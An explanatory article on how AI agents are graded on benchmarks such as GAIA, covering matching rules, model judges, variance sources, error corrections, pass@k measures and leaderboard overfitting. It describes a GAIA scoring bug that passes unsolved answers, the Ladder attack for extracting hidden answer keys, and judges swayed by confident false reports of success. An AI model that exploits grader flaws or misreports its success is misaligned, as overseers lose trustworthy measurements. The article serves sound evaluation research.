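# Reproducible verdicts in the automated grading of AI agents, and exact matching compared with averaged scores

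## What a grader does and where chance enters a score

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with some way of telling success from failure. A *grader* is a program, language model or person that judges an agent's output. Its decision on one output is a *verdict*, usually pass or fail, and a *score* is a number computed from many verdicts, usually their average.

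A *deterministic grader* always returns the same verdict on the same output, while a language model used as a grader may not. The agent usually behaves randomly too, so a published score can average over varying behavior even when the grader is deterministic. How useful a repeatable verdict is then depends on where the variation comes from.

### From a question to a score

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 466 questions that are simple for people to understand but tedious to answer. One of the easiest questions is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health website, and the correct answer is 90.

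The agent receives the question and a standing instruction to end its reply with the words "FINAL ANSWER" followed by a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. It searches the web, opens the trial's page, reads the figure and writes its reply. A program compares only the final answer, not the reasoning or browsing, with the correct one and returns a pass. Once every question has been graded this way, the score is the number of passes divided by the number of questions.

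The correct answers form the *answer key*. A key is *hidden* if the benchmark's owners keep it from the agent and its developers, as Mialon and colleagues do for 300 of GAIA's questions. Other kinds of task use hidden tests instead of answers. In the original GAIA paper, GPT-4 with plugins scored 15 percent and people scored 92 percent. The top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, dated June 2026, scored 93.36 percent.

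A grader can make two kinds of error. In a *false rejection*, it marks a correct output as a failure. In a *false acceptance*, it passes an output even though the agent did not properly do the task.

### Graders, from the most rigid to the least

Plain *exact match* passes an answer only if it equals the key character for character. This suits answers with one canonical form, such as those of a classifier that must reply either "positive" or "negative", an example from the machine-learning author Raschka. Most other answers have harmless variants, so many graders called "exact match" first apply fixed clean-up rules, for instance to capital letters and stray spaces, which makes them *quasi-exact match*. Raschka says these rules should follow from the task, and nobody should adjust them after seeing which answers failed.

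A *program check* tests a result instead of comparing text with a key. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes several. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a reported problem in a popular Python project and runs the project's test suite on the repair. The repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a whole computer, runs scripts that inspect files, settings and database contents after the agent has finished. In the guide's own example, a booking agent's last message claims success, and the check looks for the reservation in the database. Such checks are deterministic if nothing in them depends on the clock, the network or the load on the machine.

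A *model judge* is a language model that does the grading. Its task is narrow if it has the answer key. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the question, the agent's answer and the correct answer, and asked it to reply TRUE if the agent's answer contained the meaning and vital facts of the correct answer, whatever the wording.

Without a key, the judge has only a rubric, a description of what good work looks like. Anthropic's example is a refund conversation in which the judge decides, among other things, whether the agent showed empathy. Ayyagari (2026) examined two benchmarks of this kind in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. In MT-Bench, the judge marks each answer from 1 to 10, and in Arena-Hard, it picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. These tasks have no single correct answer, so a program could not grade them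 by comparison with a key.

### GAIA's matching rule

Hugging Face, the company that hosts the GAIA leaderboard, publishes the grader as a short Python program. The program uses one of three comparisons, depending on the form of the answer key.

If the key is a number, the program removes every dollar sign, percent sign and comma from the agent's answer and converts the rest to a number, which must equal the key, with no tolerance for rounding. An answer that can't be converted fails. If the key contains a comma or semicolon, the program treats it as a list. It splits both the key and the answer at every comma and semicolon, and fails the answer if the number of pieces differs. Otherwise it compares the pieces in order. If the key's piece is a number, it compares the two as numbers. If not, it compares them as text, ignoring spaces and capitalization but not punctuation. The program treats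 any other key as a string and ignores spaces, punctuation and capitalization when comparing it with the answer.

The table applies that code to some sample answers.

| Key | Agent's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | $1,000 | pass | the program deletes the dollar sign and the comma |
| 1000 | 1 000 | fail | a number with a space inside does not convert |
| 1000 | 1000 dollars | fail | the word does not convert |
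| Paris | paris. | pass | case and punctuation do not count |
| Eiffel Tower | the Eiffel Tower | fail | the article stays in |
| a, b, c | a, c, b | fail | order counts |
| White; 5876 | White; 5,876 | fail | the answer splits into three pieces, the key into two |

The first answer passes because of the clean-up; plain exact match would have rejected it. The second is just as correct, and in some countries it is the normal way to write the number. *Mind the Gap… or Not?* (2025), a study of test data in several languages, warns that some countries separate thousands with a space or a dot, and reports no known standard way to extract a number from a model's reply. Under GAIA's rule, a dot is worse than a space because the program reads "1.000" as one.

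The last row comes from the GAIA paper. The agent must answer a question about astronauts with a surname and a number of minutes, separated by a semicolon, and must "use commas as thousands separators". The answer key printed in the paper is "White; 5876". If the benchmark's data file has the same key, an agent that follows the instruction and writes "5,876" fails.

Some of the other failures are easier to defend. GAIA's standing instruction tells agents to leave out articles, units and commas in numbers unless the question specifies otherwise, and Mialon and colleagues report that models of GPT-4's level follow the format easily. Rejecting "the Eiffel Tower" is fair if the score is meant to include following that instruction. It is harder to justify if the score is meant to measure only whether agents can find facts on the web, because the agent found the fact. *Memento* (2025), which presents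 an agent tested on GAIA, objects that exact match "overlooks the diversity of expression". The same paper describes the clean-up as removing articles, which the published code does not do, so even people who rely on the rule can be mistaken about how it works.

The rule works as well as it does because the question writers aimed for questions with only one correct answer. Two other annotators independently answered each draft question, which was kept unchanged only if their answers matched each other and the writer's, as happened for 68 percent of drafts. Mialon and colleagues concede that the detail needed to ensure a single answer makes some questions unnatural, and that an ordinary user would ask something vaguer.

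Some GAIA scores come from other graders. Hazy Research's *gaia*, a grading module from a Stanford group, first applies a similar match, then sends any answer that fails to a model judge along with the key. One case in its *test_gaia_eval* pairs the answer "The capital is Paris, France" with the key "Paris". The answer fails the match and goes to the judge. Because the judge sees only failed answers, this hybrid can correct the match's false rejections but not its false acceptances. Mustahsan and colleagues used a model judge for every answer. Three figures labelled "accuracy on GAIA" can therefore come from three different graders.

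### Reproducible and wrong

One GAIA question asks the agent to work out where the spaces belong in a sequence of letters. The correct answer is "The seagull glided peacefully to my chair." A user pointed out in *Mistake in gaia's scoring function*, a discussion on the leaderboard's site, that the scoring program deletes all spaces before comparing answers. An agent would therefore pass if it answered "THESE A GULL GLIDED PEACEFULLY TO MY CHAIR" or copied back the puzzle's raw text unsolved. A maintainer at first defended the rule, then looked at the question and agreed that the designers had missed this problem.

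This verdict is perfectly reproducible, so anyone who runs the program on that answer will get the same false acceptance. Averaging over more attempts does not help, because the error is always in the same direction. With a fixed rule, though, an outsider can find the error by reading the code and prove it with a single example, as the user did.

A verdict is also reproducible only under the same version of the rule. An update to GAIA's grader on 3 November 2023 introduced the separate treatment of numbers and the splitting of lists (Hugging Face, 2023). An answer saved before the update could receive a different verdict after it.

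### Four sources of variation

Several kinds of variation can give two equally able agents different scores on a benchmark, such as 60 and 63 percent. A deterministic grader removes only one of these kinds of variation.

Exact matching removes one source of chance, which is variation in the grader. This variation can be isolated by *regrading*, or giving the same saved output to the grader again. The share of verdicts that change is the *flip rate*, though studies define it in slightly different ways. A GAIA answer regraded by the published program has a flip rate of zero. For model judges, the usual remedy is to set the temperature, the parameter that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero, which reduces flips but does not eliminate them. Ayyagari regraded answers ten times at temperature zero with four judges, whose flip rates ranged from 0.13 percent to nearly 10 percent.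 The suspected cause is in the hardware. Servers process requests in batches, and the order in which a chip adds rounded numbers can shift a result enough to change a close decision. Ayyagari treats this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

Variation in the agent shows up in a *rerun*, in which the agent attempts the same task again from the start. It may use a different search term, land on a different page and return a different number. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) calls correctness on GAIA "inherently stochastic across runs" because agents use live web results and chain many steps together. Mialon and colleagues had claimed that the benchmark is robust to the randomness of token generation because only the final answer counts, but this is true only of a reply's wording, not of whether the agent reaches the right answer. They themselves ran models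 three times where they could and averaged the results.

To measure the role of chance, Mustahsan and colleagues ran each GAIA question 64 times. For GPT-4o with web search on the hardest level, about 70 percent of the variance in results came from differences between attempts at the same question, and the rest came from differences in difficulty between questions. Their model judge may have contributed some of that 70 percent. They expected its share to be minimal but did not check.

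The choice of tasks affects a score even when the agent and grader are perfectly repeatable. In an example from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, model A correctly answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and model B answers 52, with no randomness in either model. With another 100 questions of the same kind, each total would typically differ by about five, so a lead of two is weak evidence that B is better. Rerunning the models on the same questions cannot reveal this variation. Ayyagari found that neighbouring places on a leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable more because of the choice of prompts than because of variation in the judge's verdicts, and that a deterministic judge would face the same limit.

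The remaining source of variation is the machine and the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran GAIA's 165 public questions with two harnesses. On the project's results page, *GAIA Benchmark*, o4-mini at its low reasoning setting scores 58.18 percent with one harness and 47.88 percent with the other, a difference of 17 questions. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of that gap may be the agent's own variation. The machine can also affect the score. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached 120 seconds and counted it as wrong, so a slow server could cause a failure. Anthropic reports that files left over from earlier attempts can help or hinder later ones, and that a shortage of memory can make many attempts fail together.

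The divisions between these sources are partly a matter of convention. Wang, for instance, counts prompt format and answer extraction together with the model's own sampling as "prediction noise". For judging what a deterministic grader contributes, the important division is between the grader and everything else.

### Three meanings of "probabilistic scoring"

An averaged score is most often a *pass rate*, the share of attempts that pass, used to estimate the agent's probability of success. Two related measures are *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, and *pass^k*, the chance that all k pass. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time has a pass^3 of about 42 percent. Its pass@3 is about 98 percent if the attempts are independent. The choice of measure can change a headline figure more than a change of model would. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025)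 grades GAIA answers by exact match and uses pass@k as its main metric, and *Memento* reports a pass@3 of 87.88 percent on the public questions. Neither paper's pass@k results are comparable with an average of single attempts, or with GAIA's own leaderboard, which lists only the best run.

People also call scoring probabilistic when a model judge samples its verdict. The randomness is then in the judge, so the same saved output can pass once and fail when it is graded again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured a flip rate of 13.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini as a judge at temperature 1 and 2.8 percent at temperature 0.

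In its last sense the phrase means giving an agent credit for the probability it assigned to the right answer. The answer key still determines whether the agent's answer is right, but the score also depends on how confident the agent said it was. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that is 80 percent sure of its answer gets a penalty of 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so the score penalizes bluffing more than admitting doubt. *Benchmark*, a Princeton page on the reliability of agents on GAIA, lists a Brier column beside exact-match accuracy.

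The main comparison is between exact matching and the pass rate, which can be used together. Exact matching grades a single attempt. A pass rate is the share of many attempts that succeed, so it needs a grader to judge each one. On GAIA, that grader is usually an exact-match program.

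## How wrong verdicts and random variation change an average score

A pass rate can differ from an agent's true probability of success because the grader returned wrong verdicts or because the agent happened to do better or worse than usual. Collecting more verdicts reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't reduce the shift caused by wrong verdicts, which depends on how often the grader passes failed attempts and fails successful ones.

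### The pass rate that a grader reports

Let p be the share of attempts that really succeed, a the share of correct outputs that the grader rejects, and b the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. Correct outputs contribute p(1 − a) to the pass rate and incorrect ones contribute (1 − p)b, so

observed pass rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose that p is 0.60, a is 0.10 and b is 0.02. Of 1,000 attempts, 600 are correct, and 540 of those pass. Of the 400 incorrect attempts, 8 also pass. The observed rate is 0.548, which is 5.2 percentage points too low. This error does not depend on whether the verdicts are reproducible. A program that always rejects the same tenth of correct answers produces the same average as a model judge that rejects a random tenth.

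The direction of the error depends on how good the agent is. The observed rate minus the true rate equals b − p(a + b), which is zero when p = b/(a + b). With the numbers above, this happens at a true rate of about 17 percent, and any agent with a higher true rate gets a score that is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a more lenient model judge, which rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 30 percent of incorrect ones. The scores it gives are too high for agents with a true rate below 75 percent and too low for those above it.

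Wrong verdicts also shrink the differences between scores. Each point of real improvement raises the observed rate by only 1 − a − b points, or 0.88 points in the first example and 0.6 with the lenient judge. With that judge, a real lead of 10 points would appear as a lead of 6.

### Why more verdicts do not help

The *standard error* is the usual measure of random variation in an average. It is roughly the typical distance between the average and the value it would approach with unlimited data. For N independent pass-or-fail verdicts with average s, the standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/N. For 100 tasks and an observed rate of 0.548, it is 5.0 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 45 to 65 percent, and here it happens to include the true 60 percent.

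With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the interval narrows to between 53.8 and 55.8 percent, so the true rate is now well outside it. Lee and colleagues simulated this problem with their lenient judge and 1,000 graded answers at a time. Ordinary 95 percent intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except when it was near the level at which the two kinds of error cancel.

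### Correcting the rate

Anyone who knows a and b can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed pass rate − b) / (1 − a − b).

In the example, (0.548 − 0.02)/0.88 gives back 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges, but the algebra is the same for an exact-match program.

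a and b must be estimated from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that people grade by hand and compare with the grader's verdicts. The correction assumes that the human grades are right and that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the outputs being scored. It also requires a + b to be below 1, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes as doing better than random guessing. At exactly 1, correct and incorrect outputs pass equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

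The correction assumes constant error rates, which is a strong assumption when the calibration sample is small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's error rates on 164 labeled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs. Its false acceptance rate was 3.2 percent, so any observed rate below that would give a negative corrected value, which the paper set to zero. The correction failed completely in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where a judge checking a deployed agent found no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. With an observed rate of zero, the formula returns zero or less.

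Estimating a and b also adds random error. Lee and colleagues' variance formula shows that the correction in the first example raises the standard error from 5.0 to 6.4 points with 100 tasks and a calibration sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs. The corrected score is still more accurate, because bias and chance together give the raw score a typical error of 7.2 points. With only 20 calibration outputs, the corrected score's standard error is about 8.8 points, so the raw score would usually be closer to the truth.

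*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with *prediction-powered inference*, which measures how far the judge's pass rate differs from the human one on the calibration sample and subtracts that difference from the judge's overall rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples. However, Lee and colleagues point out that it needs a calibration sample with the same share of correct answers as the outputs being scored. If 90 percent of the calibration outputs were correct, the grader in the first example would give them a pass rate 8.8 percentage points too low. Adding 8.8 points to 0.548 gives 0.636 instead of 0.60. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 0.60, as long as a and b had not changed.

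### When the error rates differ between agents

If two agents face the same a and b, the better one has the higher expected score, although its lead shrinks. The order can reverse when the error rates differ. Suppose the better agent has a true rate of 0.70 but a false rejection rate of 0.15, because it often writes its answers in a form that the grader rejects, such as "the Eiffel Tower" for "Eiffel Tower". The weaker agent has a true rate of 0.65 and a false rejection rate of 0.02. With no false acceptances, the observed rates are 0.595 and 0.637, so the weaker agent leads by 4 points. In this example, the order reverses once the better agent's false rejection rate passes 9 percent.

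Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this when comparing two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the judge it appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate (95 percent interval 7.9 to 17.3 points less). The judge told right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen, where 1 − a − b was 0.38, than for Gemma, where it was 0.09, barely better than guessing.

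Correcting both scores with the same error rates made the result worse, widening the deficit from 12.7 points to 33. A shared correction divides the observed difference by 1 − a − b, here 0.38, so it can enlarge a gap but never change its sign. Calibrating the Rogan–Gladen correction separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then stretched from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, also calibrated for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its lead of 14.9 points was about three times too large. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before trusting any comparison, which takes away much of the saving in human labor.

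### Splitting the variance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation due to the choice of tasks from the agent's own randomness. He uses the law of total variance, which splits a total into variation between groups and variation within them. Applying the same law once more separates the grader. With N tasks, K attempts at each task and R gradings of each attempt,

variance of the score = (T + U/K + G/(KR)) / N.

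T measures how much the probability of a pass differs between tasks, and U measures how much that probability differs between attempts at the same task. G measures how much the verdict varies when the same saved output is graded repeatedly, so it is zero for a deterministic grader. The formula treats tasks, attempts and gradings as independent draws.

That does not necessarily make the score more precise. For pass-or-fail verdicts, T, U and G always add up to s(1 − s), where s is the expected pass rate. For example, a judge might have a 50% chance of passing each borderline output, while a program always gives the same verdict on the same output and passes half of the borderline ones. The expected pass rate is the same for both, so the variation that the program removes from G is added to T and U, and with one attempt per task the standard error does not change.

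Miller makes a parallel argument against lowering a model's temperature to reduce noise. In his true-or-false example, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives whichever answer was more likely. This removes the variation between attempts but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the questions can't reduce that variance.

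On the leaderboards that Ayyagari studied, the judge's share of the uncertainty was small. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged ten models on Arena-Hard, the choice of prompts alone left 6 of the 9 pairs of models with adjacent ranks unresolved, and variation in single verdicts alone left 3 unresolved. Both together still left 6, because the judge's variation mostly affected pairs that the choice of prompts had already left unresolved. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, adding the judge's variation never left more than one further pair unresolved.

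### More tasks or more reruns

In the formula, N divides every term, while K divides only the variation from the agent and the grader. For a fixed total number of attempts, adding tasks therefore reduces the error at least as much as rerunning the same ones. The table assumes a deterministic grader and uses another of Miller's examples, in which the tasks' pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so T is 1/12 and U is 1/6.

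| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.9 points |

Reruns make sense when good tasks are hard to write or the benchmark is fixed, and Miller advises stopping once U/K is small compared with T. If the score is meant to describe only those tasks, T drops out, so reruns are the only way to reduce the random variation. Wang's example is a driving test whose questions are all published in advance.

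Additional tasks also have to differ enough from the old ones. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, asks each of 250 questions in ten languages. For one Anthropic model, the standard error was 0.86 points when the 2,500 versions were treated as independent, and 1.62 points after allowing for the overlap between translations.

Reruns matter more when two agents attempt the same tasks and the analyst subtracts their results task by task. A hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so much of the task variation cancels, but the agents' own randomness does not. Wang measured both kinds of variation across many benchmarks and found that randomness in answers was usually the larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8, and also averaging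 over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller's calculation for 198 tasks gives a similar but smaller benefit. The smallest difference that a paired test would detect 80 percent of the time is 13.2 points with one attempt per task and 7.5 points with ten. Detecting a 3-point difference that often would take about 970 tasks, even if the answers had no randomness. None of these methods removes the grader's bias, which cancels in a comparison only if it affects both agents equally.

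### Success at least once and success every time

A pass rate does not show how successes are spread over tasks. Let q be the agent's probability of passing one particular task, and suppose that its attempts are independent. Then

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − q)^k

pass^k = the average over tasks of q^k.

With k = 1, both equal the pass rate. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents that handle requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. A programmer can try several solutions and keep one that works, but a customer whose request fails doesn't benefit when the agent succeeds with someone else.

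Consider two agents that both average 0.5. One passes half the tasks every time, and the other passes every task half the time.

| | Half the tasks, every time | Every task, half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pass@5 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| pass^5 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Standard error, 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Standard error, 100 tasks, 10 attempts each | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |

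All of the first agent's variance is in T, and all of the second's is in U. The two agents cannot be told apart from a single run. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the pass rate. This ratio is 1 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second. It can be read as the chance that two more attempts at a task succeed, given that one already has.

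Real agents fall between these extremes. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With one of their two harnesses, the model had a pass rate of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. If every task had been equally hard, its pass@5 would have been about 88 percent and its pass^5 about 0.5 percent. So pass^k can't be calculated from the overall pass rate alone, and estimating it requires repeated attempts at each task.

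For a task with c passes in n attempts, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by C(c, k)/C(n, k) and pass@k by 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), then average over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Five passes in ten attempts give a pass^3 of 10/120, or 0.083, while the shortcut (5/10)^3 gives 0.125. The shortcut is too high on average because raising a noisy estimate to a power magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortcut with five runs per task. For a task that the agent passes half the time, this would give an average pass^2 of 0.30 instead of the true 0.25.

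Reproducible verdicts matter more for pass^k and pass@k than for a plain average. If an agent always succeeds and a judge rejects a random 10 percent of correct outputs, the pass rate is 90 percent, but pass^8 is only 43 percent. A program that always rejects the agent's answers on the same tenth of tasks leaves both at 90 percent. Random false acceptances similarly inflate pass@k. An agent that never succeeds would reach a pass@10 of 18 percent under a judge that accepts a random 2 percent of wrong outputs. A deterministic grader avoids this only if the agent keeps giving the same wrong answers. If the answers vary, each attempt is another chance to produce one that the grader accepts.

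### Answers with many parts

Multiplication has the same effect inside a single answer. If an answer has ten parts, the agent gets each part right 95 percent of the time, and exact match requires all ten, the answer passes with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Raising the accuracy per part by 4 points, to 99 percent, raises the pass rate by about 30 points, to 90 percent. Both pass rates assume that errors in different parts are independent. If errors always occurred together, the pass rate would equal the accuracy per part.

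Yao and colleagues use a rule of this kind in τ-bench. The program checks whether the final database is identical to the expected one and whether the agent's messages contain every required piece of information. It multiplies the two results, each 0 or 1, so one missing piece of information fails an otherwise correct conversation.

The grader's errors also compound across the parts of an answer. A program that wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct parts will reject nearly 10 percent of entirely correct ten-part answers. A matching rule that looks almost perfect on single items can therefore produce a false rejection rate like the one in the first example.

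### Votes that share their errors

A common way to reduce a judge's errors is to collect several verdicts and take the majority. If three judges are each wrong on 10 percent of outputs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 percent. If the three judges instead always agree on half of the outputs, whether right or wrong, and err independently only on the other half, the majority is wrong on 6.4 percent. Adding more such judges cannot bring that below 5 percent.

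The correlation between two judges' errors, written ρ, is 0.5 in this example. When N votes have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times that of one vote. They reduce random variation as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes would. At a correlation of 0.5, three votes are worth 1.5 and nine are worth 1.8, and the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2. Miller's adjustment for related questions follows the same principle, with a group of perfectly correlated questions counting as a single observation. The formula describes the variance of the average vote, so it is only a guide to how often the majority will be wrong.

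Sediqin and colleagues require a majority of three votes before a model's label can affect their verdict on an agent's run. They also cite earlier work in which confident language swayed judges checking false claims of success, so a confidently worded false report could bias all three votes in the same direction.

Asking one judge repeatedly usually gives even less, because most of its verdicts do not change on regrading. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10 percent of outputs and two gradings of the same output disagree 5 percent of the time, a flip rate within the range that Ayyagari measured. Two gradings disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − ρ) = 0.05, and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.72. Ten gradings by that judge are therefore worth about 1.3 independent votes.

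## What a hidden answer key reveals, and what all-or-nothing scoring rewards

The formulas above assume that nobody changes an agent in response to its verdicts. In practice, developers submit an agent, look at the verdict, adjust the agent and submit it again. They learn something about the hidden answer key from each verdict, and they learn the most from a reproducible one because they need to see it only once.

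### How many tries reveal an answer

Suppose a question has m possible answers and the grader returns a verdict on every try. Someone who tries the answers one by one will know the right one after at most m − 1 tries, because if all of those fail, only one answer is left. If the grader reports a verdict for each question, they can test an answer to every question in the same submission, so three submissions reveal the entire key of a four-option multiple-choice test, however long it is.

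A model judge that makes random errors only slows this down, because the developer can submit the same answer several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge makes the same errors every time, the developer learns which answers it accepts, and that is enough to get a high score.

A large set of possible answers gives much better protection. If the answer is an integer from 0 to 99,999, a blind guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing, and a failed guess rules out only one number. One bit of information settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The first verdict on a four-option question gives 0.81 of the 2 bits needed to identify the answer, while the first verdict on the integer gives about 0.0002 of the 16.6 bits needed. But agents rarely guess blindly, and an agent that has narrowed the integer down to two candidates needs only one verdict to choose between them.

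### Leaderboards that show only totals

Many leaderboards publish only a total score, with no verdicts on individual questions. An entrant can still work out the answer key if the total is exact. On a test of n true-or-false questions, the entrant can submit any list of answers, then change one answer at a time and see whether the total goes up or down. After n submissions, the entrant knows every answer.

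Rounding the total score hides the effect of changing one answer, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that still works when scores are rounded. The attack targets Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions where entrants upload lists of answers. The attacker uploads random lists, keeps those that score at least half, and submits the majority answer to each question among the lists kept. Each of these lists agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines their small advantages.

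With 4,000 true-or-false questions, the lists the attacker keeps are right about 50.6 percent of the time on average. After 400 random lists, the majority answers should be right about 57 percent of the time on those questions, even though the attacker knows nothing about the subject. On any other questions, they would still be right half the time. The attacker has *overfitted* to the leaderboard, which means the score has improved on these questions but not in general.

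Blum and Hardt prove that the attacker's gain grows with the square root of k/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions. The proof holds even with rounding errors of up to 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to hinder the attack.

The same attack would achieve almost nothing against integer answers. On 300 questions with 100,000 possible answers each, a random list gets 0.003 questions right on average, so nearly all lists would score zero.

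### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defense publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best. With a margin of 2 points and a best score of 60 percent, a submission that gets 61 percent right still shows as 60, and one that gets 62.6 percent right shows as 62. This stops the attacker from sorting random lists into slightly good and slightly bad ones.

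The proof starts from the easy case, in which the entrant fixes all k submissions before the organizers draw the questions. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded results is likely to stray from its expected value. The chance that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is then at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

This no longer applies when a later submission depends on earlier scores, because those scores depend on the questions. Blum and Hardt handle this by counting the possible histories of published scores. If the entrant follows a fixed strategy, each history determines the next submission. The list of all possible submissions is therefore fixed before anyone draws the questions, and the inequality applies to the whole list.

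The bound on the error is tighter when fewer histories are possible, and the Ladder limits their number because a score can rise by the margin only a limited number of times. With a margin of 10 points, there are about 2^144 possible histories for 100 submissions and 2^183 for 1,000, by Blum and Hardt's count. If a leaderboard published every score, rounded to the nearest 10 points, there would be about 2^346 for 100 submissions and 2^3,459 for 1,000. The possible error grows roughly with the square root of the exponent, so going from 100 to 1,000 submissions hardly increases it under the Ladder but more than triples it under the ordinary leaderboard.

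With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability. No method can do better than a constant times (log(k)/n)^(1/2), even if the entrant fixes every submission in advance. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, and it assumes that the questions are drawn independently from one population and that the score on each question is bounded. Blum and Hardt cite earlier proofs that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can score every submission accurately when there are more than about n² adaptive submissions.

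Giving each team its own Ladder also requires limiting each team to one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds, up to logarithmic factors.

The Ladder is deterministic, so protecting a key does not require random verdicts, although Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found that a randomized version reduces the error rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). Even the deterministic version is not fully reproducible across teams, because two teams that submit identical answers can see different scores if their previous bests differ.

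### The reusable holdout

A *holdout* is a set of data that an analyst keeps aside to test a model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a program called Thresholdout that lets the analyst use the same holdout many times. It works as follows:

1. For each model that the analyst proposes, the program computes the accuracy on a public training set and on the hidden holdout.
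2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted by much.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and subtracts one from a budget, B.
4. Once the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

Without noise, an analyst could submit two models whose answers differ on a single question and learn the verdict on that question from the difference in their scores. With noise, any result the program returns is nearly as likely whether that question was marked right or wrong, a property known as differential privacy. The program also needs a budget, because fresh noise averages out over many results.

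Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all m answers are within τ of the truth until the budget B runs out. This requires at most on the order of B × log(m)/τ² holdout items, so m can be very large as long as few of the models overfit. The holdout items must be drawn independently, and each result must lie between 0 and 1.

In the Thresholdout experiment, the labels were random, so no model could truly exceed 50 percent accuracy. The analyst used 10,000 holdout items to choose 500 useful-looking variables and then tested the model on the same items. The ordinary holdout reported an accuracy of over 63 percent. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, but the experiment used less noise than the proof requires. Under the theorem's constants, answering 100 queries to within 10 percentage points with a budget of 10 would require about 14 million hidden items. Agent benchmarks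 have only hundreds of tasks, so the theorem supports the design but gives them no usable guarantee.

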